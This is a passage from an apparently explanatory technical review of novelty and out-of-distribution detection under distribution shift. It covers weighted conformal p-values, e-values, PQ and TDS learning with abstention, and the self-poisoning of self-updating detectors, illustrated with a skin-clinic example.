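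If the clinic knows which photographs came from phones, it can calibrate those and the rest separately. Each group then has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, whatever the mix, as long as photographs within each group look the same as before. But if only 100 of its 1,000 calibration photographs came from phones, no phone photograph can have a p-value below about 0.01. The clinic also has to know in advance which groups matter.

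A more general solution is to give each calibration input a weight. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced weighted conformal inference, and Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, extended it to outlier detection. The weight is the density ratio between familiar deployment inputs and old data:

w(x) = p_T0(x) / p_S(x)

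The weighted p-value replaces each count with a sum of weights:

p_w(x) = (w(x) + total weight of calibration inputs with scores ≥ s(x)) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration inputs)

In the clinic, a phone photograph has weight 35/10 = 3.5 and a camera photograph has weight 65/90 ≈ 0.72. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 calibration photographs score at least as high as a new photograph.

| Source | Calibration photographs | Weight of each | Number scoring at least as high | Their total weight |
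|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 900 | 0.72 | 27 | 19.5 |
| Phone | 100 | 3.5 | 23 | 80.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 50 | 100 |

The ordinary p-value is 51/1,001, or about 0.05. The weighted p-value is about 100/1,000, or 0.10, which matches the false alarm rate at that score after the shift.

To see why weighting works in general, suppose we know the n+1 inputs but not which one came from deployment. Each input's chance of being the deployment input is proportional to its weight. The p-value is the share of the total weight held by inputs that score at least as high as the deployment input, including itself. It is at most α only if the deployment input is among the top scorers that together hold at most a share α of the weight, and the chance of that is at most α.

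The method requires the shift to stay within the range of the old data, because reweighting camera photographs cannot show how phone photographs would score. This condition does not apply to novel inputs, which can come from any distribution.

### Controlling the FDR with weights

Jin and Candès show that weighted p-values can lose the positive dependence that the BH proof relies on. They therefore propose a different procedure:

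1. For each new input j, treat it as an extra calibration input and recompute the p-values of all the others.
2. Run BH on these values with the p-value of j set to zero, and let r_j be the number of flags.
3. Make j a candidate if its own weighted p-value is at most q·r_j/m.
4. Remove some candidates, usually by a random rule, because the numbers r_j can differ between inputs.

If the weights are exact and the inputs are independent, the FDR is at most (1−π)q for any sample size. The extra steps may make little difference in practice, since ordinary BH on weighted p-values also controlled the FDR in all the reported experiments.

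One experiment used records of a bank's marketing calls and treated the successful calls, about 11% of the total, as outliers. Jin and Candès knew the exact weights because they had chosen the test records themselves, making older, married, educated and housed clients more common than in the calibration data. The two procedures disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 test records. The weights kept the FDR within its limit but did not improve the score, and a detector trained on only one class of calls found far fewer successful calls than a classifier trained on both.

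### When the weights are unknown

A designer who created the shift knows the density ratio. For example, to balance the sexes, a bank might add extra transactions by women to its reference set of normal transactions. It could then calculate the weights from its own sampling rule. In most other cases, the designer has to estimate the ratio. Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun (2026) use weighted p-values in *ConfHIT* to check whether a batch of computer-designed molecules contains a useful one, and write that success "hinges on accurate density ratio estimation".

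Jin and Candès bound the damage from poor estimates. Suppose the designer estimates the weights from separate data, and no estimate is too high or too low by more than a factor γ. Then

FDR ≤ qγ² / (1 + q(γ² − 1)/m)

In a large batch, this bound is close to qγ². If the permitted FDR is 10%, the bound is 22% when the weights are wrong by up to a factor of 1.5, and 40% when they are wrong by up to a factor of 2. The bound depends on the largest weight error for any input, and errors are likely to be largest for kinds of input that are rare in the old data.

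Novel inputs make the weights harder to estimate, because the weights require the distribution of *familiar* deployment inputs and an unlabelled sample also contains novel ones. A domain discriminator trained on that sample estimates p_T/p_S instead of p_T0/p_S, so it gives novel inputs high weights, as if they were familiar inputs that had become more common. Suppose it gives a rash photograph a weight of 50, and the 999 calibration photographs have an average weight of 1. Even if the rash scores above all of them, its p-value is 50/1,049 = 0.048, compared with 0.001 if its weight were 1.

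If the two samples are very easy to tell apart, as can happen with classifiers that screen text for safety, the estimated ratio is close to zero for nearly all the old data. Recalibrating on recent unlabelled inputs would make the weights unnecessary, but any novel inputs among them could raise the threshold.

### Fewer effective calibration inputs

Even exact weights have a cost, because a few heavily weighted inputs can dominate the calibration set. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

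n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals n when all weights are the same. For the clinic's 1,000 calibration photographs, the shift towards phones reduces it to about 590. In the earlier example, where photographs taken through a magnifying lens grow from 0.5% to 30%, five calibration photographs have a weight of 60 each and the other 995 have a weight of 0.70 each, so the effective sample size is 54.

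The new input's own weight also sets a minimum for its p-value. A photograph taken through the lens can't have a p-value below 60/1,060 = 0.057, however unusual the condition it shows, so the clinic would never flag it at a permitted false alarm rate of 5%.

Hennhöfer and Preisach warn that the effective sample size (n_eff) doesn't fully determine how well novel inputs are detected. Two calibration sets can have the same n_eff even if the heavy weights fall on high-scoring inputs in one and low-scoring inputs in the other. In the first set, a novel input has to outscore the heavily weighted inputs to get a small p-value. A designer should therefore also check how much weight lies among the highest calibration scores.

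The weighted guarantee, like the ordinary one, holds on average over calibration sets. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, study whether a guarantee holds for the particular data in hand. They address a related problem, where a model outputs a set of possible answers that should contain the right one. When the method splits the old data into training and calibration sets, their result needs almost no assumptions beyond covariate shift.

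### Using the data more efficiently

Splitting the old data between training and calibration leaves fewer inputs for each. Several methods lessen this reduction in data, but their guarantees still depend on exchangeability or on a known shift.

*Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) uses the unlabelled deployment data to train the score. The method splits the old data in two, then trains a classifier to tell the first part from a mixture of the second part and the deployment data. Training treats everything in the mixture alike, so familiar deployment inputs remain exchangeable with the second part of the old data, which serves as the calibration set. The classifier can therefore learn what novel inputs look like without losing control of the false discovery rate. Under background shift, however, the classifier, like any domain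 discriminator, can mistake familiar groups that have become more common for novel ones.

Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, use all the old data for both training and calibration instead of splitting it. Their method replaces p-values with *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the input is familiar, so a large e-value is evidence of novelty. For example, the chance that a familiar input has an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1/20.

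For a score threshold T, the e-value of a new input is zero if its score is below T. Otherwise it is

e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of old inputs with scores ≥ T)

If 4 of 999 old inputs reach T, a new input that also reaches T has an e-value of 1,000/5 = 200. When T is fixed and five of the 1,000 scores reach it, a familiar new input has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being one of them, so its average e-value is 200 × 5/1,000 = 1. Lee and colleagues choose T from the data so that the average stays at or below 1.

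For m inputs and a target FDR of q, the e-value version of BH flags the k inputs with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all k of those e-values are at least m/(qk). Each false flag adds 1/k to the share of false flags, and 1/k is at most q/m times that input's e-value. A familiar input's e-value averages at most 1, so each familiar input adds at most q/m on average, and all of them together add at most q. This argument works however the e-values depend on one another, so the designer can let the data choose a different model for each new input. Doing the same with p-values can break FDR control.

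Using all the old data also allows stronger evidence that an input is novel. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 old photographs and tests 1,000 new ones with a permitted FDR of 10%. With half the old photographs used for training, BH must flag at least 20 inputs if it flags any. The basic e-value method uses all the old photographs, and its minimum is 10. Its result also doesn't depend on a random split, which a user could repeat until it gave the flags they wanted. Lee and colleagues extend the method to shifted familiar inputs, but assume the shift is known.

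Another approach is to test whether an input is unusual for its circumstances. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bicycle-hire scheme where demand peaks at about 8:00 and 18:00, so a number of rentals that is normal at 8:00 could be a novelty at another time. A localized p-value therefore gives more weight to calibration inputs from similar circumstances. This reduces the effective sample size, and with little calibration data a localized p-value can perform worse than an ordinary one.

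To offset the loss, Wu and colleagues also use the deployment inputs to estimate which scores are normal in each set of circumstances. Some of these inputs may be novel, so they correct for them with an estimated density ratio. They then rank the new input's result among the calibration inputs' results, which keeps the p-value valid even if the ratio is inaccurate.

Their FDR theorem still assumes that the distribution of circumstances does not change after deployment. In their experiments, the method also kept the FDR within its limit under some such shifts, but they do not prove that it always will. For the clinic, the circumstance could be the type of camera, and the theorem would then require the share of phone photographs to stay at 10%.

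## Can a classifier be kept accurate under any shift by letting it abstain?

A classifier that may abstain can stay accurate under any shift in its inputs, provided that the same labelling rule, from a known class of rules, holds before and after deployment. However, it may have to abstain on nearly everything. The aim is to avoid wrong answers rather than to identify novel inputs, so the classifier can decline to label a strange photograph without deciding whether it shows a new disease or a mole seen through a new camera.

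Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call this *PQ learning*, after P, the distribution of the old data, and Q, that of the deployment data. The learner receives labelled old inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs. It returns a classifier h and a set of inputs to accept, and rejects all others. For any P and Q, with probability at least 1−δ, the sum of two rates must be at most ε:

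- the *error rate*, which is the share of deployment inputs that the learner accepts and h labels wrongly
- the *rejection rate*, which is the share of inputs from the *old* distribution that the learner rejects

The error rate is a share of all deployment inputs, including those the learner rejects. If it is 2% and the learner rejects 90% of inputs, a fifth of the answers it gives are wrong.

The second condition concerns old data because no fixed limit on rejections could hold for deployment data. If every new photograph comes from an unfamiliar camera, it may be right to reject them all. But a low rejection rate r on old data limits rejections after a milder shift. The rate in deployment is at most r plus the *total variation distance* between P and Q, the largest difference between any set of inputs' probabilities under the two distributions. If no kind of input becomes more than Λ times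 as common, the rate is also at most Λr.

Suppose r is 1% and no new diseases appear. If phone photographs rise from 10% to 35% of the clinic's photographs, the distance is 0.25 and Λ is 3.5, so the clinic rejects at most 3.5% of new photographs. If photographs taken through a magnifying lens rise from 0.5% to 30%, it rejects at most 30.5%. With an entirely new camera, the distance is 1 and there is no limit on how many it may reject.

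### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for a second classifier that fits the old data equally well but gives different answers in deployment. It works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h to the labelled old data, and accept all inputs for now.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every old input, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most accepted deployment inputs.
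3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment sample, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop.

Take classifiers that call a number positive if it exceeds some threshold. The old inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the deployment inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Suppose first that all the old inputs are labelled negative, so the true threshold could be anywhere above 1. If h calls every number negative, Rejectron finds a rule with its threshold just above the largest old input. This rule also fits the old data but disagrees with h on half the deployment inputs, so Rejectron rejects everything above 1. If the true threshold is 1.5, this prevents errors on a quarter of the deployment inputs but also rejects a quarter that h would have labelled correctly.

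Now suppose the old labels change from negative to positive at about 0.6. Every threshold rule that fits these labels marks all inputs above 1 as positive, so Rejectron accepts those inputs and labels them correctly. If the designer instead allows the positive inputs to fill any single interval, that interval could end at 1.1 or 1.9, so Rejectron again rejects everything above 1. Rejectron's rejections therefore depend on which rules the designer considers possible, not only on how far an input is from the old data.

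The error rate is low because Rejectron cannot stop while h is wrong on accepted inputs that make up more than a share ε of the deployment sample. The true rule is in the class and agrees with all the old labels, so it is always a candidate in step 2, and it would disagree with h on those inputs. The rejection rate is low because Rejectron never rejects an old input in its sample. It also stops within 1/ε rounds, so the rejected region is simple enough for this to carry over to new inputs from the old distribution.

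A learner needs unlabelled deployment data to decide where to abstain. Suppose the positive inputs fill one interval, but all 1,000 training inputs are negative. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs, and a learner with only the training data can't abstain on every gap without abstaining on almost everything. If the learner also has 10,000 unlabelled deployment inputs, with 800 in one gap and at most 30 in any other, it can abstain on the gap with 800 and call everything else negative. It then makes at most 30 errors on these inputs, because the positive inputs all lie in a single gap.

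### How much data the guarantee needs

With n labelled old inputs, n unlabelled deployment inputs and a class with VC dimension d, let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

If Rejectron runs with ε = ε*, then with probability at least 1−δ its rejection rate is at most ε* and its error rate is at most 2ε*. The table gives these limits for δ = 0.01.

| VC dimension d | Rejection and error limits, n = 10,000 | Rejection and error limits, n = 1,000,000 |
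|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% and 19% | 1.1% and 2.2% |
| 10 | 29% and 57% | 3.4% and 6.8% |
| 100 | 90% and no limit | 11% and 22% |

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limits shrink in proportion to √(d/n), compared with d/n for ordinary learning without a shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many labelled inputs, instead of twice as many.

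A version of the guarantee also holds against an attacker who sees h and then replaces any of the test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple case with eight handwritten lower-case letters. Their attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted thousands of copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides what to reject without using test data, failed on these copies. With a domain discriminator, Goldwasser and colleagues could reject most of the copies while rejecting few ordinary letters.

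In a second test, the deployment data included capital letters. The discriminator and SelectiveNet both did well, mostly by rejecting the capitals. But a capital A belonged to the same class as a lower-case a, so these rejections would be false alarms for a detector meant to find new classes.

The discriminator is the simplest form of a variant called URejectron, which ignores the old labels. The full URejectron looks for any two rules that agree with each other on the old inputs but disagree in deployment. It works with any number of classes, but can reject inputs needlessly. In the threshold example, it would reject everything above 1 even when the old labels change at 0.6.

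### What if the input belongs to a new class?

The guarantee assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a filter for illegal images, where the assumption fails if the law changes. A new disease doesn't necessarily violate the assumption. In another of their examples, a system trained before 2019 sorts lung scans into normal and abnormal, and the correct label for a scan that shows COVID-19 is "abnormal".

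The skin clinic's classifier can answer only "mole" or "melanoma", and neither is correct for a rash. The theorem still requires a true rule that gives every input one of the two labels. If this rule and h both label rashes as moles, h's answers count as correct under the theorem. Rejectron has no basis for rejecting the rashes if every rule that fits the old data labels them as moles, just as every threshold rule that fit the data labeled 1.5 as positive.

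The clinic could use broader labels, such as "harmless" and "needs a doctor", so that every rash has a correct one. Or it could label inputs by whether they are novel. All the old inputs are then labeled "familiar", and the class of rules must contain one that labels every novel input "novel" and every familiar input "familiar". Goldwasser and colleagues mention learning from such one-sided labels as a useful form of anomaly detection.

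If h classifies every input as familiar, step 2 of Rejectron searches for the rule that flags the most deployment inputs without flagging any old ones. The methods of Blanchard and colleagues and of Wald and Saria search for the same rule when β is zero, but Rejectron repeats the search until little remains to flag.

The guarantee then covers missed novelties, but only as a share of all deployment inputs:

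π × (share of novel inputs missed) ≤ 2ε*

Even for a class with VC dimension 1 and a million inputs in each sample, the right side of the bound is 2.2%, so if 1% of deployment inputs are novel, a detector that misses all of them still satisfies the bound.

PQ learning also gives no general guarantee about false alarms after a shift, so it is compatible with Wald and Saria's proof that no detector can always tell a shifted familiar group from a new class. In their example, either of two unfamiliar-looking groups might be the new class, and a PQ learner may reject both. Their measure of error would count the rejected examples from the shifted familiar group as false alarms, but PQ learning counts rejections only on the old distribution.

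### The problem of computing what to reject

Step 2 of Rejectron can be very slow. The learner builds an artificial dataset that contains each old input n+1 times with the label h gives it, and each accepted deployment input once with the opposite label. It then has to find the rule that makes the fewest errors on this dataset. This is NP-hard even for very simple classes of rules, so there is probably no general method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

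*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proves that a class is efficiently PQ-learnable exactly when it is efficiently reliably learnable. *Reliable learning* is an easier task in which the learner must almost never call a negative input positive, and must find nearly as many positives as the best rule that makes no such mistakes.

Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains a classifier and divides the inputs by the label it predicts. Within each part, it repeatedly trains a reliable learner to tell deployment data from old data, and rejects the inputs that learner identifies as deployment data. The inputs are divided because a single simple discriminator can fail on all of them together. Suppose the classifier and the discriminator must both be lines through the origin, the old inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and deployment adds two more,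 v and −v. Such a line always puts opposite points on different sides, so none can separate the old pair from the new pair. But the classifier labels only one point from each pair positive, and a line can separate those two points.

Reliable learning is still hard for some simple classes. *Conjunctions* are rules such as "dark and asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm". An efficient way to learn them reliably would also give an efficient way to learn any rule that joins several conjunctions with "or", a problem researchers have worked on since 1984. By contrast, parity rules, which check whether an odd number of chosen features are present, are efficiently PQ-learnable, because the learner can reject every input whose label the old data don't determine.

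### Accepting or refusing the whole deployment sample

A learner could instead make one decision about all the deployment data. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines this approach as *TDS learning*. The learner sees the same data as in PQ learning and either rejects the deployment distribution or accepts it and returns a classifier. With high probability, it must accept if the inputs haven't shifted, and any classifier it returns must have error at most ε in deployment.

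Their main method compares *moments*, which are averages of products of up to k features:

1. Estimate all the moments in the deployment data, and refuse if any differs noticeably from its value in the old distribution.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree k to the old labels and classify inputs by its sign.

This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial. If the moments match, the squared difference has about the same average before and after deployment, so a polynomial close to the right answer on old data stays close on new data. The method requires low-degree polynomials that tightly bound the true rule from above and below.

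It gives efficient algorithms for several classes, but only when the old inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution or uniformly random bits. Even then, some classes have no efficient TDS learner. For convex sets in d dimensions with normally distributed inputs, ordinary learning takes roughly 2^√d time, while every TDS learner needs time exponential in d. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) comes somewhat closer to practice. It gives a polynomial-time method for networks with one hidden layer, but the training inputs must be bounded and satisfy a technical condition on their spread.

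The moment test can refuse the whole sample because of a tiny shift, so the clinic could lose its classifier because a few photographs out of thousands were unusual. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents TDS learners that accept shifts with a total variation distance up to about the permitted error.

For several basic classes, such as decision trees, they also gave the first PQ learners whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features. Each learner searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on deployment inputs than on the old distribution. In some region where that polynomial is large, nearly all the inputs must be outliers, so the learner rejects the region and repeats the search. It can reject many deployment inputs this way while rejecting few that resemble old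 data.

"Efficient" has a limited meaning here. For *halfspaces*, which divide inputs by a flat boundary, and normally distributed training inputs, the running time is about d raised to a multiple of log(1/ε) if some halfspace makes no errors. Otherwise, the exponent grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for an error of 10%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a newer PQ learner that also fits a polynomial and then filters the deployment inputs.

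### Refusing everything is no easier

Judging a whole sample is no easier than judging each input, at least for learners that must work with every training distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* by showing how to turn any efficient TDS learner of this kind into an efficient PQ learner. The reverse conversion was already known.

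If the TDS learner accepts the deployment sample, the PQ learner can use the TDS learner's classifier and reject nothing. If the TDS learner refuses the sample, it has detected a difference between two samples of m inputs. Suppose we replace the old inputs in a sample with deployment inputs, one at a time. The chance of acceptance falls over the whole sequence, so at least one replacement must lower it by about 1/m or more. Placing a new input at that position and running the TDS learner gives a very weak test of whether the input comes from the old or the deployment data.

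The algorithm combines many such tests into a branching program, which sends each input through a series of decisions to one of many regions. It treats three kinds of region differently:

- If the TDS learner accepts the data within a region, the algorithm uses its classifier there.
- If a region contains almost no old data, the algorithm rejects its inputs.
- If a region contains almost no deployment data, any answer will do, because errors there hardly affect the total.

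This result shows what is possible in principle, but the number of levels in the program grows as m², so with 10,000 inputs per sample it has at least 100 million levels. The main consequence is that the difficulties of PQ learning also apply to TDS learning, so efficient methods for classes as simple as conjunctions or halfspaces probably need assumptions about the training distribution. It is still unknown whether the two tasks are equally hard for a fixed training distribution.

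Klivans, Patel and colleagues got around the difficulty by letting the learner obtain the correct label of any input it chooses. Such a learner can PQ-learn halfspaces efficiently for all training and deployment distributions, and it obtains these labels before it receives any deployment data. But the inputs it chooses may be artificial, and a dermatologist could not give a meaningful label to an image that resembles no real skin.

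### When no rule is perfect

Most of these results assume that some rule in the class is always right. When none is, the usual measure of the problem is λ, the smallest total of old error and deployment error that any single rule in the class achieves. The method of Klivans, Patel and colleagues then turns a TDS learner with error proportional to λ into a PQ learner with

rejection rate O(η) and error rate O(λ/η)

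plus terms that shrink with more data. The designer chooses η, and the notation O(·) hides constant factors. Halving the permitted rejection rate doubles the error limit. No learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited data and computing power.

Suppose ten kinds of photograph each make up 1% of the old data, and after deployment these ten kinds make up all the data in equal parts. The correct label of one kind has changed. A rule with the new label is wrong on 1% of the old data and never wrong in deployment, so λ is 1%. The learner has no deployment labels, so it can't identify which kind changed. It can accept all ten kinds, with an error rate of 10% in deployment, or reject all ten, with a rejection rate of 10% on the old data. If deployment contained only four of the kinds, including the changed one, the error rate from accepting them would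 be 25% and the rejection rate from rejecting them would be 4%. In both cases the two rates multiply to 1%, which is λ.

At the best balance, both rates are near √λ, which is 10% when λ is 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar limit. If the best rule is wrong on up to 1% of inputs both before and after deployment, no learner can guarantee that both rates stay below 3.5%. For a task like skin diagnosis, where experts disagree about some labels, this limit may be a more serious obstacle than computing time.

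### What abstaining costs

The guarantee can hold even when the classifier is useless. If the clinic replaces its camera and the new photographs look unlike all the old ones, a PQ learner may reject every one of them, so the dermatologist has to examine every patient. The guarantee still holds because the learner's error rate is zero and its rejection rate is low on the old distribution, which no longer occurs.

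*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to sequences of actions and has the same drawback. The learner imitates an expert. At each step it compares its choice with those of a few other policies that also fit the expert's recorded behaviour, and it stops at the first disagreement. The paper's example is a self-driving car, trained on dry roads, that pulls over in a blizzard. The theory limits how often the car stops on dry roads but sets no fixed limit for snow.

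A PQ learner can also reject some groups of people more often than others. If few of the clinic's old photographs show dark skin, it may reject many more photographs of dark-skinned patients while keeping its overall rejection rate low. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense.

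## What happens when a detector updates itself on unlabelled inputs?

A detector that updates itself can improve greatly when novel inputs are common. When they are rare, it may mistake familiar inputs for novel ones, learn from them, and end up worse than if it had never changed. Leaving the detector unchanged is also risky, because a fixed threshold can produce far more false alarms than intended. Unlabelled data can't fully solve this, because drift in familiar inputs can look exactly like the arrival of novel ones.

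### Detectors with a memory

DART, the detector with two moving prototypes, keeps only averages of past inputs. Memory-bank detectors store the features of individual inputs and score later inputs against them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose AdaODD, which starts with the features of all the training inputs. It handles each new input as follows:

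1. It finds the input's nearest neighbours in the store and averages their distances. Distances to entries stored as novel count several times over (5 times on CIFAR-10 and 10 times on ImageNet).
2. It flags the input if the average exceeds a threshold t.
3. It stores the input as novel if the average is above γt, and as familiar if it is below t/γ. The margin γ is at least 1, and a larger margin keeps more doubtful inputs out.

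Without the multiplier, a second rash would look ordinary once the first was in the store. If the threshold is 1 and the nearest entry to a new photograph is a stored rash at distance 0.7, the detector would accept the photograph based on the plain distance. Multiplying that distance by 5 gives 3.5, so the detector flags the photograph.

AdaODD reduced average FPR@95 (the share of novel inputs accepted) from 31% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 54% to 16% on ImageNet, compared with the same kind of detector without updates. However, these tests used only novel inputs after the threshold was set. When Zhang and colleagues re-tested familiar ImageNet images after the updates, the false alarm rate had risen from 5% to 6.9%. On CIFAR-10, results were about as good when they tested shuffled mixtures of familiar and novel images.

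*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps two stores. One holds features from the training data and never changes. The other is a queue of limited size for the most novel-looking inputs so far. When the queue is full, a new input replaces the least novel-looking entry only if it looks more novel than that entry. An input's final score rises with its similarity to the queue and falls with its similarity to the training data.

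On CIFAR-100, a standard nearest-neighbour detector had an FPR@95 of 54% on novel images, such as house numbers, that were unlike the familiar ones. The method cut this to 25%. On novel images that resembled the familiar ones, it cut FPR@95 only from 61% to 57%. Very large queues made detection worse because they filled with familiar inputs.

### How wrong entries lead to more wrong entries

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) models what happens when a detector mistakenly stores familiar inputs as novel ones. For example, if moles are familiar and rashes are novel, storing a mole as a rash makes similar moles look more novel, so the detector becomes more likely to store them too.

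Let ρ be the share of entries that are wrong. A batch adds k entries, which brings the total to n, and a share w of the new entries is wrong. Then

new ρ = ρ + (k/n)(w − ρ)

On average, w depends on how many entries are already wrong. In Balachandran's measurements, a straight line fits this relationship almost perfectly:

w = a + bρ

Here a is the share of new entries that would be wrong if the store were clean, and b is the strength of the feedback. The store settles where new entries are wrong as often as existing ones, so w = ρ and

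ρ* = a / (1−b)

If this exceeds 1, or if b is at least 1, the store eventually contains almost nothing but wrong entries.

Balachandran measured a = 0.17 and b = 0.77 when 10% of inputs were novel. Suppose a store has 90 entries, of which 18 (20%) are wrong, and a batch adds ten more. With these values, the expected wrong share among the new entries is 0.17 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 32%, which raises the overall share to 21%. As more batches arrive, the overall share keeps rising toward 0.17/(1 − 0.77) = 74%. Without feedback (b = 0), it would settle at 17%.

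The table applies the formula to the values measured at each novel share.

| Novel share π | a | b | Long-run share of wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

The feedback is strongest when novel inputs are common, but there are then few errors for it to amplify. When only 1% of inputs are novel, there is hardly any feedback, but 94% of new entries would be wrong even if the store contained no errors.

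### Why few novel inputs are dangerous

The detectors in these experiments store a fixed share of every batch, whether or not the batch contains anything novel. Suppose the skin clinic's detector stores the six most unusual of every 60 photographs. If 1% of photographs show rashes, a batch contains 0.6 rashes on average, so at least 90% of the entries must be wrong even if the detector ranks every photograph perfectly. The problem is worse if the rashes arrive in bursts, as in an outbreak, because a batch full of rashes still adds only six correct entries and the many batches without rashes add only wrong ones.

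Balachandran tested 96 settings, each combining a network, familiar data and novel data, across images, text and scanned documents. In bursty streams with at most 10% novel inputs, the detector that stored supposedly novel inputs had an average AUROC 0.163 lower than the same detector without updates. More than 90% of the stored inputs were familiar. With 1% novel inputs, AUROC fell in all 96 settings. In a test on 12 settings, storing a larger share of each batch increased the loss, from 0.08 at 5% to 0.37 at 50%.

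A second detector, which stored the most familiar-looking inputs as familiar, lost only 0.026. Its mistakes are novel inputs that it stores as familiar, and few inputs are novel when π is small.

Balachandran repeated the experiments with new random seeds, using the same code and the same 96 settings, and the average losses were 0.114 and 0.028. The damage therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of streams, but its size is uncertain. No other group has repeated the experiments.

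The results also don't show that the published versions of AdaODD and OODD collapse in this way, because the tested detectors work differently. AdaODD stores an input only if its score passes a threshold, so it may store nothing from an ordinary batch. OODD chooses queue entries by comparing inputs with its fixed training store, so wrong entries don't make further ones more likely. Its queue can still fill with familiar inputs. Yang and colleagues ran one test with 10,000 familiar and 100 novel images. The novel images could have filled at most 5% of a 2,048-entry queue, the size Yang and colleagues used for ImageNet.

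Balachandran describes the collapse as a phase transition at a critical share of novel inputs, and reports that the predicted critical share matched the observed one in all 96 settings. This match is weak support for the theory, because the critical share is defined as the lowest at which at least half the entries end up wrong, and at least half were already wrong at 1%, the lowest share tested. The more dramatic transition, which requires b to be at least 1, did not occur in the store of "novel" inputs in any setting.

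### Evidence from other detectors

Zhang and colleagues found a related failure in a variant of AdaODD that compares an input's distances to familiar and novel examples. Its AUROC was 0.998 with real novel examples, but 0.018 when it had to collect its own, which is an almost perfectly reversed ranking. They attribute this to the store of collected examples being empty at the start and containing wrong entries later.

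*DynProto* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups stored inputs into prototypes of novel classes. After a starting period, the detector uses a score that depends on those prototypes to choose which new inputs to store, so it has the feedback loop that Balachandran describes. Its FPR@95 on an ImageNet benchmark was still 11.6% lower than that of the strongest earlier method, so a detector can work well despite the loop.

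*TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a self-updating detector can still work when novel inputs are few. TINS uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text. It starts with a list of words unrelated to the familiar classes and flags images that match those words better than they match the class names. It then converts suspicious images into further "words" and adds them to the list. The table shows FPR@95 when the familiar images come from ImageNet and the novel ones are photographs of scenes. InterNeg is an earlier self-updating detector, and NegLabel keeps a fixed list.

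| Familiar inputs per novel input | TINS | InterNeg | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 2.3% | 3.8% | 20.5% |
| 50 to 1 | 12.2% | 15.7% | 20.5% |

Both self-updating detectors got worse as novel inputs became rarer, but they still beat the fixed list when about 2% of inputs were novel. TINS also did well when all the familiar images arrived before any novel ones, the order most likely to fill the list with mistakes. Unlike Balachandran's detectors, TINS adds an entry only if the image's score passes a fixed cut-off.

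Without its safeguards, TINS had an average FPR@95 of 44% over four novel datasets, worse than NegLabel's 25%. Most of these errors came from the growing list, which made every image look more novel. Dividing the list into groups and averaging their scores reduced the rate to 24%, and shuffling entries between groups reduced it further to 10%. Keeping new entries away from the familiar classes then reduced it to 7%. Contamination by familiar inputs therefore added to the errors in these tests, but less than the growing list did.

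Self-updating classifiers can fail in a similar way, by assigning almost every input to a few classes. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a check for this failure. The system periodically reclassifies a set of stored inputs, measures the share that falls into the most common class, and can reset itself if that share is too high.

### Storing only what a fixed reserve supports

Balachandran's first repair, WARDEN, breaks the feedback loop by choosing new entries without using the store. It compares each input with a fixed reserve of familiar inputs to get a conformal p-value, converts that into an e-value, and uses the e-value version of the BH procedure to decide which inputs to store. In the experiments, only inputs with p-values below about 0.006 could be stored. Few familiar inputs score that low, and their number doesn't depend on what the store already contains.

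At most 11% of WARDEN's entries were wrong in the main experiments, and its false alarm rate averaged 5.6%, within the permitted 10%. These protections hold even if an attacker chooses the novel inputs, but the attacker can evade detection by making them resemble familiar ones. In one test, this reduced the detection rate from 62% to 0.4% without increasing false alarms.

The guarantee assumes that familiar deployment inputs are exchangeable with the reserve, so it can fail under background shift. In the experiments, the reserve came from the same test data as the familiar inputs in the stream. For its reserve, a clinic would need recent photographs that someone had confirmed as familiar.

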